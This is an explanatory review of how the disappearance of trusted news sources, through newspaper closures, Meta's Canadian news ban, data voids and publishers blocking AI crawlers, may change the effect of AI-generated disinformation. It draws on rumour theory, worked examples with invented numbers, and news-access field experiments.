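# How the loss of trusted news sources changes the effect of AI-generated disinformation

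## The question and what would answer it

AI-generated disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes wholly or partly with generative AI and spreads to deceive, for political ends or for money. Whether it does more damage where people have lost reliable news is an open question. The question has become practical because news is disappearing as newspapers close, platforms block outlets, and many publishers refuse access to AI systems.

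On Facebook in Canada, for example, people cannot see what real news outlets publish, but they can see fake news written by AI. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there since a 2023 law required it and Google to pay publishers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). Heer's *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (2026) noted that the block still stood in November 2026, when Meta hoped to restore news by the end of the year. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traced 340 Facebook pages, most of them run from Vietnam, that post AI-fabricated stories about politics, celebrities and sport and earn advertising money from the traffic. Of the 5,894 posts it checked on the pages that cover Canadian news, 54% were false or unsupported.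 Typically a post took a real topic and added an invented quotation or statistic. The operators reuse one template for politicians from opposing parties, which suggests that they care more about clicks than about who wins.

The same network also targets readers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe, where Meta does not block news. *Vietnam disinformation pages masquerade as Australian news sites* (Reinwald, 2026) describes similar pages in Australia, with names such as Australia Times and The Australian Bulletin. Fake news pages can therefore exist without a news ban, so finding them under a ban does not show that the ban made room for them. A ban might still change how many people the pages reach and how many of those people believe them, but counting the pages does not measure either effect.

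### Reliable sources and believed sources

Misinformation is any false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it, so it includes disinformation. The page operator who had AI invent a rumour spreads disinformation, while someone who passes it on in good faith spreads misinformation. Most studies measure misinformation because researchers can check whether a post is false but can seldom establish who made it, with what tools and why. These studies' findings apply to AI-generated disinformation only to the extent that readers respond to both in the same way.

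A trusted source is an outlet or institution that follows standards for checking and correcting what it publishes, and that its audience believes. Researchers measure reliability and audience trust separately, and often use independent raters for reliability. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) took their lists of sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation whose staff rate outlets for accuracy and political bias. They classed 3,369 sites with high marks for factual reporting as reputable and 710 with low marks as misinformation sites. A low-quality site is one that fails such raters' basic standards of accuracy and transparency.

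Researchers have to ask people what they believe. In *The News Canadians Actually See*, Lavigne, Park and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,500 Canadians to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they would consider various kinds of post about a major political event to be "news". Posts from news organisations scored above 7 in every age group, and posts from friends and family averaged 5.4. Respondents aged 18 to 34 also rated posts from influencers above the midpoint. The team then used a language model to code 160,000 YouTube and TikTok transcripts, and found that influencers made claims without attribution more often than news organisations did (76% against 31%). Considering a post to be news is not quite the same as believing it, but the findings suggest that a source can attract an audience without following journalistic standards.

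AI-generated posts fared worst in that survey, and most respondents refused to count them as news however often they saw them. But the question told respondents what kind of post to imagine, so the result may not apply to posts disguised as news. The Australian pages, for example, carried logos and profiles that made them look like real news outlets. Scammers in Canada have used a similar disguise. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams* (Lavigne, Abrahams et al., 2025) found more than 40 Facebook pages that shared AI-generated ads made to look like legitimate news during the 2025 election campaign. Many ads on the platform impersonated the broadcasters CBC and CTV. Canadians could not see these broadcasters' own posts there, but people can still trust an outlet's name after its posts disappear from their feed.

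The effect of losing a news source depends on whether the source was reliable and whether people believed it. False belief in a town may barely change when a careful newspaper that nobody believed shuts down, and it could even fall when a popular but careless page disappears. The worry about missing news concerns sources that were both reliable and believed, because readers would have used them to judge false claims.

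### How a trusted source goes missing

Across a whole country, news outlets close slowly. The United States lost 136 newspapers in a year and nearly 3,500 over two decades, according to a count by Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, reported by Poynter (2025). *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from the Canadian union Unifor to the culture minister, gives a figure of 142 local outlets lost in five years. Each closure affects the people of one town or county, who still have national news, television and everything else online. A place with no local news outlet, or almost none, is called a news desert.

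Many people who have lost local news don't seem to miss it. Pew Research Center (2024) found that 63% of Americans thought their local outlets were doing very or somewhat well financially. *Many people who live in "local news deserts" don't feel deprived* describes a Medill-Qualtrics survey that compared 500 residents of news-desert counties with 500 residents of counties rich in news. The two groups consumed news at nearly the same rate, and people in the deserts appeared satisfied with social media, television and other substitutes.

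A news ban is a platform's decision to block news outlets' content for all users in a country. It affects every outlet together and almost immediately, but only on that platform, so people can still visit a newspaper's website directly. Bridgman estimated in *When Journalism is Turned Off* that after the Canadian ban, national outlets lost about 64% of their Facebook engagement and local outlets about 85%. Canadians kept using social media for news. According to the Centre d'études sur les médias' *Digital News Report 2026*, 53% of Canadian respondents had done so in the previous week, 9 points more than a year earlier.

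More than two years into the ban, most users had not noticed it. In the survey behind *The News Canadians Actually See*, only 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users knew that Canadian outlets could not publish there, and about three in ten on each platform believed that they could. Among those who knew, 45% had started to visit news websites directly. Awareness therefore affects the size of the loss, because people can partly make up for a ban by finding news elsewhere but have a reason to do so only if they notice it.

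Sometimes no trusted source has ever covered the subject. A data void is a search query or question for which little or no reliable material exists online. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) gave the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. A search for the name returned mostly pages that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone could have built a website about the place and, with a little search optimisation, got it onto the first page of results. On Microsoft's Bing, users went past that page in fewer than 3% of queries.

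Such a gap can be harmless for years and then matter within hours. Few people searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Before reporters had published much, activists on Twitter and Reddit falsely tied the town and the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa, and their story reached the first page of search results. A data void affects only people who search for that subject, and they get little warning because the search engine returns a page of results either way. Golebiewski and boyd add in a later edition of their report that voids are often difficult to detect, even for people looking for them.

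Finally, an outlet can stay open to human readers but shut out AI systems. Site owners do this mainly through robots.txt, a file listing which pages automated visitors, called crawlers, may fetch. Compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The rate among reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% by May 2025. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, tracks a different sample of about 500 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* and finds that roughly half block at least one AI crawler.

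These figures need careful reading because the bots do different jobs. Training bots collect text that companies use to build a model. Retrieval bots fetch web pages when a user asks a question, so that a chatbot can write its answer from them. A publisher may block one kind and allow the other. In the IPTC sample, 38.1% of sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, but only 24.8% blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages on request. By contrast, an analysis by the marketing firm BuzzStream, described in Search Engine Journal, found that 71% of 100 top news sites in the United States and the United Kingdom blocked at least one retrieval bot. An outlet that blocks a chatbot's retrieval bot may be missing from that chatbot's answers for users everywhere, and those users have no easy way to learn which outlets blocked it.

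### From production to action

Whether a piece of disinformation is effective depends on four steps: someone produces it, people see it, some of them believe it, and some act on that belief. The production figures for the Facebook network are firm. Its operators published 355,296 posts from 2025 onwards, including 3,919 on the busiest day. The network's more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares are a rough indicator of exposure. That total covers several countries, includes comments mocking the posts, and does not show how many people saw a post.

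Neither number measures belief. The fact-check found that many posts were false, but it does not show that readers believed them. Operations also seek different actions from readers. A political campaign wants votes and a fraudster wants a bank transfer, but a page funded by advertising needs only visits to its website. It earns the same whether or not the visitor believes the story, so a finding about exposure cannot be treated as a finding about belief.

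Exposure to false content can be measured by volume or by share, and a news ban can raise the share without changing the volume. Volume is how much false content people see or engage with. Share is its proportion of all the news they see or engage with. For example, if a Facebook user sees 90 reliable news posts and 10 false ones a month, and a ban removes 60 of the reliable posts, the volume of false content stays at 10 posts but its share rises from 10% to 25%. If the number of false posts then doubles, the volume rises to 20 and the share to 40%.

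The false share of what people see can rise because falsehoods increase or because reliable news decreases. In *The News Canadians Actually See*, respondents reported seeing AI-generated political posts on social media nearly as often as posts from traditional media. We can't tell from that comparison alone whether AI posts have increased or news posts have decreased. The number of falsehoods people see is the better guide to their effect if exposure alone persuades, but the share matters more if reliable reports counteract the false ones that appear beside them.

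### The comparison that would settle it

A false claim that a town council has secretly sold the local reservoir might persuade more people if the town has lost its trusted local paper. To find out, a researcher would need to know how many people believe the claim in four situations: with and without the paper, and in each case with and without the claim in circulation. The percentages below are invented.

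| People who believe the claim (invented figures) | Falsehood does not circulate | Falsehood circulates | Effect of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted source present | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Trusted source absent | 15% | 31% | 16 points |

Some people believe the claim even where nobody is spreading it, because they guess, or distrust the council anyway. With the paper present, the falsehood lifts belief by 8 percentage points. With the paper absent, it lifts belief by 16. The interaction effect is the difference between what a falsehood does to belief when trusted sources are absent and what it does when they are present:

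(31 − 15) − (18 − 10) = 16 − 8 = 8 percentage points.

Comparing only the places where the falsehood circulates is a common shortcut, but here it overstates the interaction effect. It gives a gap of 13 points (31% against 18%), and 5 of those points existed before the falsehood, because people without a paper were already more likely to be wrong about the council (15% against 10%). If belief in the town without a paper had risen from 15% to only 23%, that town would still have had more believers than the town with one, but the falsehood would have added 8 points in both and the interaction effect would be zero. A higher level of false belief in places without news is therefore not enough to show an interaction effect. It may instead show that news keeps people informed, which is a less surprising finding.

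Whether losing the paper changes the effect of a falsehood can also depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the table, the falsehood multiplies belief by 1.8 where the paper exists and by about 2.1 where it does not, so the effect is larger without the paper on both measures. If belief without the paper had instead risen from 15% to 27%, the interaction effect would be 4 points, but belief would have grown 1.8 times in both towns. Points are the better measure of how many extra people a falsehood misleads.

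An interaction effect can also arise at different steps, either because more people see a falsehood or because it persuades more of those who do. Suppose 40% of people in the town with a paper see the falsehood, and seeing it raises belief among them by 20 percentage points. Belief across the whole town then rises by 8 points. Without the paper, the rise would be 16 points if 80% of people saw the falsehood and it was equally persuasive. It would also be 16 points if only 40% saw it but belief among them rose by 40 points. Changing what appears in people's feeds might address the wider exposure, while addressing the stronger persuasion requires something readers can check the claim against.

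The Canadian case fills very little of this table. Facebook in Canada roughly fits the cell where the source is absent and the falsehood circulates, although screenshots of news articles still get through. The cell where the source is present can be filled with the same network's output in countries without a ban, and with YouTube, where Canadian outlets do publish. The Star's *AI 'slopaganda' polluting Canada separatism conversation* (2026) reported that 20 inauthentic YouTube channels still drew over 40 million views in a year with videos about Alberta's secession. All of this evidence concerns views and engagement. It doesn't include the percentage of people who believed a claim, and none of it covers the column where the falsehood is absent.

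Even comparing all four cells would be misleading if the people in them differed in other ways. Towns that lose their newspaper may already be poorer or more distrustful, and either could make a rumour spread more easily. Researchers can deal with this by assigning people to conditions at random or by finding a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not others. Canada's ban is a candidate because it removed news from Canadians' Facebook feeds but not from Americans'. However, the ban did not determine which Canadians saw a given falsehood, so researchers who rely on it still have to find a comparable group that the falsehood never reached.

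## Theory: why missing news could strengthen or weaken deception

Researchers studying rumour linked missing news to false belief long before generative AI existed. A rumour is an unverified report that people take seriously and pass on outside official channels. It may turn out to be true, and most people who spread one believe it, as Donovan (2007) notes in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*. Rumour theory therefore explains what people do with a doubtful claim better than it explains why someone fabricated it.

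### Rumour as a substitute for news

The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman set out the best-known theory in a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They claimed that rumours about a subject circulate in a group in proportion to the subject's importance and its ambiguity in the members' lives. Their 1947 book, *The Psychology of Rumor*, expressed this as R ~ i × a, where R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is how much the subject matters to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence. Because the two terms multiply, there should be no rumour if nobody cares about the subject or if the facts are plain.

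A missing news source is only one cause of ambiguity. Allport and Postman's paper also lists conflicting reports that seem equally credible, and distrust of the government and its censors. Their book adds people's unwillingness to accept the facts in the news, according to Smithsonian magazine's *World War II 'Rumor Clinics' Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*. Reopening a newspaper would restore a missing source but might do little about the other causes.

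Allport and Postman had some evidence from the months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when many Americans doubted the official account of the losses. On 20 February 1942 the researchers asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the official report had stated, and 68% thought so. President Roosevelt defended the report in a broadcast three days later. On 25 February the researchers questioned a similar group. About two thirds of the students who had missed the speech still doubted the report, compared with roughly 44% of those who had heard or read it. A trusted speaker seems to have changed many minds. However, the students chose whether to follow the speech, and those who did may already have trusted Roosevelt more.

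The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in *Improvised news* (1966), treated rumour as a way for a group to work out what is happening. In his encyclopedia article *Rumor*, he argued that people normally get news from authoritative channels but have to rely on one another when they want more news than those channels supply. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) point out in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* that supply can fail either because outlets are silent or because nobody trusts them. Citizens of the former Soviet bloc, for example, had plenty of official news but distrusted it and routinely relied on rumour.

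Demand for news matters as much as its supply. That would explain why the lack of coverage of Sutherland Springs was harmless until the shooting made many people want news about the town.

More rumour does not always mean more false belief. Theodore Caplow, cited in Shibutani's article, studied American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War and found that many reports became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers tried to check what they heard and stopped listening to people who had proved unreliable. According to DiFonzo and Bordia, one rumour in the week after the bombing of Hiroshima was that the Allies had used a fine mist of gasoline, but another correctly attributed the explosion to the splitting of small particles. Shibutani concluded from many such cases that people judge rumours critically when excitement is mild and relax their standards when it is intense.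 His theory therefore predicts more informal talk wherever news is scarce, but a large rise in error mainly during crises.

### What later researchers disputed

Shibutani thought that Allport and Postman had identified the right variables, but noted that nobody had demonstrated exactly how they were related. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour in a girls' school after the principal had abruptly removed four students from class. Students passed it on far more when the issue was important to them, and the researchers found no sign that it became distorted as it spread. The experiment gives some support to the importance term, but does not establish that importance and ambiguity multiply.

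Critics also questioned whether rumour needs a shortage of news. According to Donovan, Rosnow and Fine argued in 1976 that a free and divided press can add to confusion because outlets contradict one another. Knopf, who studied rumours during the American urban riots of the late 1960s, thought that much of the ambiguity came from the conflict between the groups involved. The rumour that Paul McCartney had died and been replaced by a lookalike is hard to blame on missing information, since reporters confirmed that he was alive and believers took the denials as evidence of a cover-up. On this view, a town with several conflicting news sources could have more rumours than a town with one, and losing a source could even reduce them.

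People do not seem to treat rumour and news as simple substitutes. *Testing Shibutani's Prediction Of Information Seeking Behavior In Rumor* (2001) used a survey of 1,042 households in Memphis, Tennessee, from 1990, after Iben Browning had predicted an imminent earthquake. Households that made more use of official sources also made more use of informal ones, as Shibutani had expected. Worry presumably drove people to both. The survey doesn't show what those households would have done if the official sources had disappeared.

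These ideas don't apply directly to disinformation, because someone produces it for a purpose. Shibutani doubted that propagandists could reliably plant rumours, since a group reshapes a story until its members find it plausible. He thought it more effective to exploit rumours already going around. A social media post is easier to control than a spoken rumour, because people can share it without changing a word, but it still has to seem plausible to the people who see it.

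### How a reader weighs a false report against a true one

Bayesian updating is a standard model of how a rational person revises a belief when new evidence arrives. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A town has no plans to raise its property tax, so the true increase is 0%, but a false report gives it as 4%. A reader starts with an estimate of 0%. The reader gives each piece of information a precision, which is a measure of confidence in it (statisticians define it as one divided by the variance). The new estimate is an average weighted by precision:

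estimate = sum of (precision × value) ÷ sum of precisions

The reader's starting estimate is 0%, with precision 1. The false report puts the figure at 4%, but it comes from an unfamiliar page, so the reader gives it a precision of only 0.5. The trusted local paper reports the correct figure of 0%, with precision 2. A reader who sees both reports moves to (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0) ÷ 3.5 = 0.57%. Without the paper's report, the estimate moves to (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 1.5 = 1.33%. Losing the paper's report more than doubles the effect of the false report, even though the reader trusts the false report no more than before.

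Now suppose the false report carries the paper's name and logo, and the reader mistakes it for the paper's own reporting and gives it a precision of 2.

| Reader's estimate of the tax rise (true figure: 0%) | Real paper still reports | Real paper has gone |
|---|---|---|
| False report comes from an unfamiliar page | 0.57% | 1.33% |
| False report passes as the trusted paper | 1.60% | 2.67% |

Without the falsehood, the reader would have stayed at 0%, so each figure in the table is also the size of the falsehood's effect. Losing the paper increases that effect in both rows, with an interaction effect of 0.76 points for the unfamiliar page and 1.07 points for the impersonator.

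But closing a paper can also change which row of the table applies. An impersonator depends on readers remembering the paper and trusting its name. If an impersonator was already active while the paper was publishing, the reader's estimate was 1.60%. If the paper closes and people forget it, the same fake has only the effect of an unfamiliar page, and the estimate falls to 1.33%. If the paper closes and its reputation survives, the estimate rises to 2.67%, the worst result in the table. Whether losing a source strengthens or weakens deception can therefore depend on whether anyone impersonates it and how long its audience remembers it. Some fake sites do use the names of closed newspapers. A news ban leaves outlets operating elsewhere, so Canadians had no reason to forget the names CBC and CTV.

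The example is also unusually simple because the reader starts from the right answer. A reader who had expected a 2% rise would be wrong even if nobody spread a falsehood. The newspaper's report alone would lower that reader's estimate to 0.67%, and adding the false report would raise it to 1.14%. Without the newspaper, the estimate would stay at 2%, and the false report would raise it to 2.67%. After the false report, the two estimates differ by 1.52 points, but the interaction effect, meaning how much losing the newspaper changes the effect of the false report, is only 0.19 points. Most of the gap comes from the reader's original mistake, which the newspaper would have reduced. *Not who you think?* (Anspach and Carlson, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,079 Americans designed around the possibility that some people hold misinformed beliefs without ever having encountered misinformation.

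A trusted paper can also protect readers from a falsehood it never mentions. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the council has secretly sold the reservoir, and a 90% chance that the paper would have found out about any sale and reported it. If the paper has published nothing, the reader should lower the chance of a sale to about 1%. A post that is four times as likely to appear if the sale is real would then raise it to about 4%. In a town without a paper, the lack of coverage is not evidence against a sale, so the same post raises the chance from 10% to 31%. Sceptics reasoned this way in internet newsgroups that Donovan studied, often asking why the news media had not reported an alleged kidnapping. Believers sometimes answered that the shopping mall's management or Disney had paid everyone to keep quiet. This protection therefore works only for readers who trust the outlet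 to publish what it knows.

The precision numbers are a crude way to represent trust. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) treats a partly trusting reader as giving some weight to the possibility that the source works as described and the rest to another account of how it produces its reports. Combining sources also doesn't always produce an average of them. In the model in *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (2025), the beliefs of a person who follows two sources can move in the opposite direction from the one that a disinformation source intended, depending on how clear each source's signal is relative to its noise. That reversal requires a second source, so someone who has lost the reliable one could not benefit from it.

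### The cost of filling a gap

Missing news might also affect how much disinformation people produce. Suppose a website in a small town could earn $60 a month from advertising (all figures here are invented). If writers charge $20 an article, filling the site with 60 articles a month costs $1,200, and the owner loses $1,140. With AI, the articles cost 5 cents each, or $3 in total, and the owner makes $57. AI lowers the monthly revenue the site needs to break even from $1,200 to $3, so an owner could profit in places that would have earned too little to attract anyone before.

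Cheap AI-generated articles are useful for disinformation only if readers believe them. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) measured how much participants trusted fake news articles about climate, gender and vaccines, written by humans and by AI. In this experiment, participants trusted the two kinds equally overall, but trusted the AI articles more when they argued against vaccines.

The cost argument explains why small places become worth targeting, but it may not favour places without news. If the town still had a newspaper that took two thirds of the readers, the fake site would earn $20 a month instead of $60, which would still leave a profit of $17. When articles cost almost nothing, an operator can afford to target every town, which would fit the Facebook network that publishes for Canada, the United States and Europe. But if each site also cost $30 a month for hosting and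 for replacing pages that Facebook removes, the operator would make $27 in the town without a paper and lose $13 in the town with one. So whether AI draws operators towards news deserts in particular depends on costs other than writing.

### Why missing news might make falsehoods less effective

People who lose their local paper may stop following local affairs, and so see fewer falsehoods as well as less news. In the earlier reservoir example, 40% of the town saw the claim and it raised belief among them by 20 percentage points, or 8 points across the town. If the claim were twice as persuasive without the paper but only 15% of people saw it, belief across the town would rise by just 6 points. In Allport and Postman's formula, losing the news makes a subject more ambiguous, but also less important to people who never hear that the council is discussing the reservoir. If importance falls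 by more than ambiguity rises, there should be less rumour. Disinformation that adds an invented quotation to a real story would also lose some of its audience, since fewer people would know the story.

Readers might also become warier once they know that reliable reports are missing. In the tax example, the absence of the paper raised the effect of the unfamiliar page from 0.57 to 1.33 points. If readers cut the precision they assigned to the page from 0.5 to about 0.17, its effect would return to 0.57, and if they cut it further, the effect would be smaller than before the paper disappeared. But most Canadian Facebook users had not noticed the ban, so they had no reason to become warier. Suspicion of unfamiliar pages also doesn't protect readers from a fake that looks like a familiar outlet.

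Wariness can also do harm if people extend it to reliable sources. *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026) simulates a population that shares a stock of trust, as a village might share a pasture. People can deplete the stock through what they choose to give their attention to, and as it shrinks, everyone has to make more effort to engage with credible information. The controlled simulation cannot show how quickly this happens in a real town. But it shows why general distrust could make falsehoods easier to adopt and harder to correct, while careful reading could have the opposite effect.

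Another objection is that many people seek out falsehoods because they want them. Allport and Postman thought that rumours circulate because they explain and relieve emotional tension. In a collection of 1,000 American rumours from 1942, 66% were hostile stories about a group such as Jews, Black Americans, the Army or the country's allies, and 25% expressed fear. People who wanted someone to blame for shortages could find a suitable rumour. Donovan saw something similar in a newsgroup discussion of a story about kidnappers who lured women into vans by offering them a part in a pizza commercial. When a sceptic identified it as a hoax, the woman who had posted it could not see why anyone would object to reminding women about predators. The story's defenders argued that even a false warning might prevent an abduction.

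If demand of this kind explains most false belief, a newspaper's closure should make little difference, and the interaction effect would be close to zero. People who want a hostile story about the council would have found one anyway and dismissed the paper's correction. But the supply and demand theories can both be partly right, because people differ in how strongly they want a story to be true. The Pearl Harbor survey is consistent with a mixture, since Roosevelt's speech seems to have persuaded some doubters and left others unmoved. A missing source would then matter most for people who have no firm wish either way. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to see whether false belief rises among those people after a source disappears, or only among people who were already hostile.

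### When the share of misinformation rises

In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022), Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier asked whether it does more good to make people reject misinformation or to make them accept reliable news. According to Price (2022) in *Getting consumers to trust quality information is critical*, the researchers simulated people whose news was 5% misinformation and 95% reliable information, classified by whether the source regularly shared false stories. Each person had some tendency to accept each kind. The researchers then computed a global information score, the share of accepted reliable items minus the share of accepted misinformation.

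Small increases in the acceptance of reliable news, such as 1%, improved the score more than cutting the acceptance of misinformation to zero, according to the summary that Nieman Lab (2022) quoted. When misinformation made up 10% of the news, Price reports, an increase of 3 percentage points was still enough. The reason is mostly arithmetic. Let m be the share of misinformation, r the rate at which people accept reliable items, and f the rate at which they accept false ones. In simplified form:

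score = (1 − m) × r − m × f

Ending all acceptance of misinformation adds m × f to the score, while raising the acceptance of reliable news by d adds (1 − m) × d. The second change raises the score more whenever d is greater than m × f ÷ (1 − m), which is small when misinformation is rare.

As reliable news disappears from a feed, the increase in acceptance of reliable news needed to match the effect of ending all belief in false items grows quickly. If, for illustration, people accept 15% of the false items they see, acceptance of reliable news in the earlier Facebook example would have to rise by 1.7 percentage points when 10% of the feed is false, by 5 points at 25% and by 10 at 40%. Large changes in trust are hard to achieve, so the case for concentrating on reliable news weakens as misinformation takes up more of the feed. Acerbi and colleagues found their result robust "within plausible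 limits", but they modelled people who get most of their news from reliable sources, which may not be true of people whose platform has removed news outlets from their feeds.

In the same calculation, most of the damage comes from losing reliable news. If people accept 60% of the reliable items they see, the score falls from 52.5 to 30 as misinformation rises from 10% to 40% of the feed. Of that 22.5-point fall, 18 points come from the drop in accepted reliable news and 4.5 from the rise in accepted falsehoods. But because the score uses shares of the feed, it would stay the same if people saw half as much reliable news and half as much misinformation.

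The model also does not test the interaction effect. It takes the rate at which people accept misinformation as an input, so in the basic version a person is just as likely to believe a falsehood with reliable news available as without it. The researchers also tried versions in which accepting misinformation reduced trust in reliable news or increased the supply of falsehoods, and their conclusion held. Those versions do not test whether losing reliable news, as in news deserts and bans, makes people more or less likely to believe misinformation.

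Finally, the score gives every accepted item equal weight. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) describes events in which misinformation had harmful consequences, including for people's health. One false claim about a medicine could do more harm than ten accurate reports about a council meeting do good. If accepted falsehoods counted ten times as much in the score, then even with misinformation at 5% of the news, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by 7.9 points instead of 0.8 to improve the score as much as ending all belief in misinformation would. Where people see no reliable news at all, making them more willing to accept it has no effect until someone gets it to them, which researchers have tried in field trials.

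## Experiments that give people news or take it away

Several teams have randomly assigned people to get more or less news, so that the two groups should be otherwise alike. Some added news accounts to people's feeds, and others took away whole platforms. Most also measured what people knew or believed.

### Adding reliable news

In March 2024, Sacha Altay, Emma Hoes and Magdalena Wojcieszak ran a field experiment with 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany. Every participant had to follow two new accounts, turn on notifications and upload screenshots as proof. One group followed mainstream news organisations, and the other followed accounts about cooking, films or art. According to UC Davis' *Does Following News on Social Media Help People Tell Fact from Fiction?*, the news group learned more about current affairs, held more accurate beliefs about political issues and was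 better at telling true news stories from false ones. It also trusted journalists and news organisations more.

The researchers did nothing to reduce the misleading content in anyone's feed, so its volume should have stayed about the same while its share fell. People still became more accurate, which is some evidence that reliable reports counteract false ones.

However, people can get better at telling true stories from false ones without rejecting more of the false ones. If someone who accepts 60% of true stories and 15% of false ones starts to accept 65% of true stories, the gap widens from 45 to 50 points, but the person still believes just as many false stories. Part of the news group's improvement may be of this kind, because the group had become more aware of true stories. UC Davis reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much two extra accounts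 would help someone whose feed is full of fabricated stories.

Some participants had not known they could get news on these platforms, especially on WhatsApp, which many people use only for private messages. Just over half said they would keep following the news accounts after the experiment. People may therefore see little news on social media partly because they do not know it is there.

In the earlier tax example, a reader's first trusted paper reduces the error caused by a false report more than a second one does. A false report from an unfamiliar page moved the reader's estimate to 1.33% without a paper and to 0.57% with one, a difference of 0.76 points. A second, equally trusted paper that reported independently would lower the estimate by only another 0.21 points, to 0.36%. If real readers behave similarly, an experiment that gives people more news in France and Germany, where news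 is already easy to find, would understate what people lose when their last source disappears.

Researchers have also tried giving people fact-checks. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues encouraged people in South Africa to follow biweekly fact-checks, sent over WhatsApp as text messages or podcasts, for six months, far longer than most experiments of this type last. Participants absorbed much of the content and became better at discerning misinformation. But the result may not carry over to ordinary news, because a fact-check service directly addresses claims that are already spreading, while a local paper mostly reports on other things.

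### Taking a platform away

In the largest removal experiments, researchers paid people to stay off an entire platform. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. During the five weeks when only the first group was still being paid, 15 to 20% of that group used the platform on a typical day, compared with nearly 90% of the others.

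People who left Facebook did not fully replace the news they had seen there. In the comparison group, those whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. People who left spent roughly one more minute a day in news apps and eight more in other social apps such as YouTube and Snapchat. They reported getting political information about one fewer time a week than the comparison group, which averaged 26. They even reported getting less of it from online news outlets and television, perhaps because they had been reaching those outlets through Facebook.

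The researchers tested news knowledge by asking participants to pick out real recent events from plausible ones that had not happened. They tested what they called fact knowledge by asking participants to distinguish true statements from misinformation circulating about subjects such as COVID-19 and fraudulent ballots. Leaving Facebook lowered news knowledge by 0.098 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary), or about 18% of the gap between people with and without a college degree. An earlier experiment led by Allcott, with 2,897 Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections, found an effect of similar size.

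Fact knowledge, by contrast, rose by 0.042 standard deviations, or about 7% of the college gap. This result is less certain because the researchers tested many outcomes, which makes a few chance findings likely. It would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.012), but it did not pass the stricter threshold they had set in advance to account for the number of tests. Leaving Instagram had no detectable effect on the overall knowledge score.

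The answers to individual questions suggest two separate effects. People who left Facebook were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court, and more likely to believe, falsely, that Donald Trump had stopped holding rallies because of COVID-19. The researchers included the rally story as a placebo, not as an example of circulating misinformation, so this result resembles the column of the reservoir table in which nobody spreads the falsehood and people without the paper are still wrong more often. But people who left were less likely to believe the widely circulating claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Both patterns rest on a handful of questions, so they are weaker evidence than the overall scores.

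### Why deactivation does not isolate the loss of news

Deactivation removes true and false content together. In the reservoir example, 18% of people believe the false claim when the paper exists and the falsehood circulates. If both disappear, 15% believe it. An experiment comparing these two conditions would show a 3-point fall in false belief, so losing the paper might seem harmless.

The comparison leaves out people who see the falsehood but have no newspaper. In the original example, 31% of them believe it, which gives an interaction effect of 8 points. If only 23% believed it, the interaction effect would be zero. The deactivation experiment would show the same 3-point fall in both cases. People who deactivate Facebook also keep their other news sources, so the experiment removes only part of what a newspaper closure would.

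In Brazil, false stories often reach voters as videos, images and audio messages. For three weeks before the 2022 general election, researchers paid people to turn off automatic media downloads on WhatsApp and to avoid opening any media they received (Ventura and Tucker, 2025, *Deactivation Experiments*). They then showed participants four true and four false headlines, and asked which they had seen before and which they believed. The treatment reduced exposure to false headlines in particular, but it did not make participants better at judging which headlines were true or reduce political polarisation.

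The researchers considered that experiment too small to detect modest effects, so they ran a larger one around the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, with 2,220 people in the final sample. For four weeks, some participants again avoided media, while others limited WhatsApp to five minutes a day. The comparison group changed its behaviour for only three days. Participants who cut back saw less misinformation and less true news, and again their judgments of accuracy did not change.

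One explanation for the lack of change is that losing true news cancelled out the benefit of seeing fewer falsehoods. This fits the larger experiment better than the first one, in which people mainly saw fewer false headlines. Another explanation is that people judge a headline mostly by whether it seems plausible or suits their politics, so having seen it before makes little difference. If so, the number of falsehoods in a feed is a poor guide to how many people believe them. A 2020 Facebook experiment listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* gives some support to this view. It found that reshared posts increased the political news people saw without detectably changing their beliefs or opinions.

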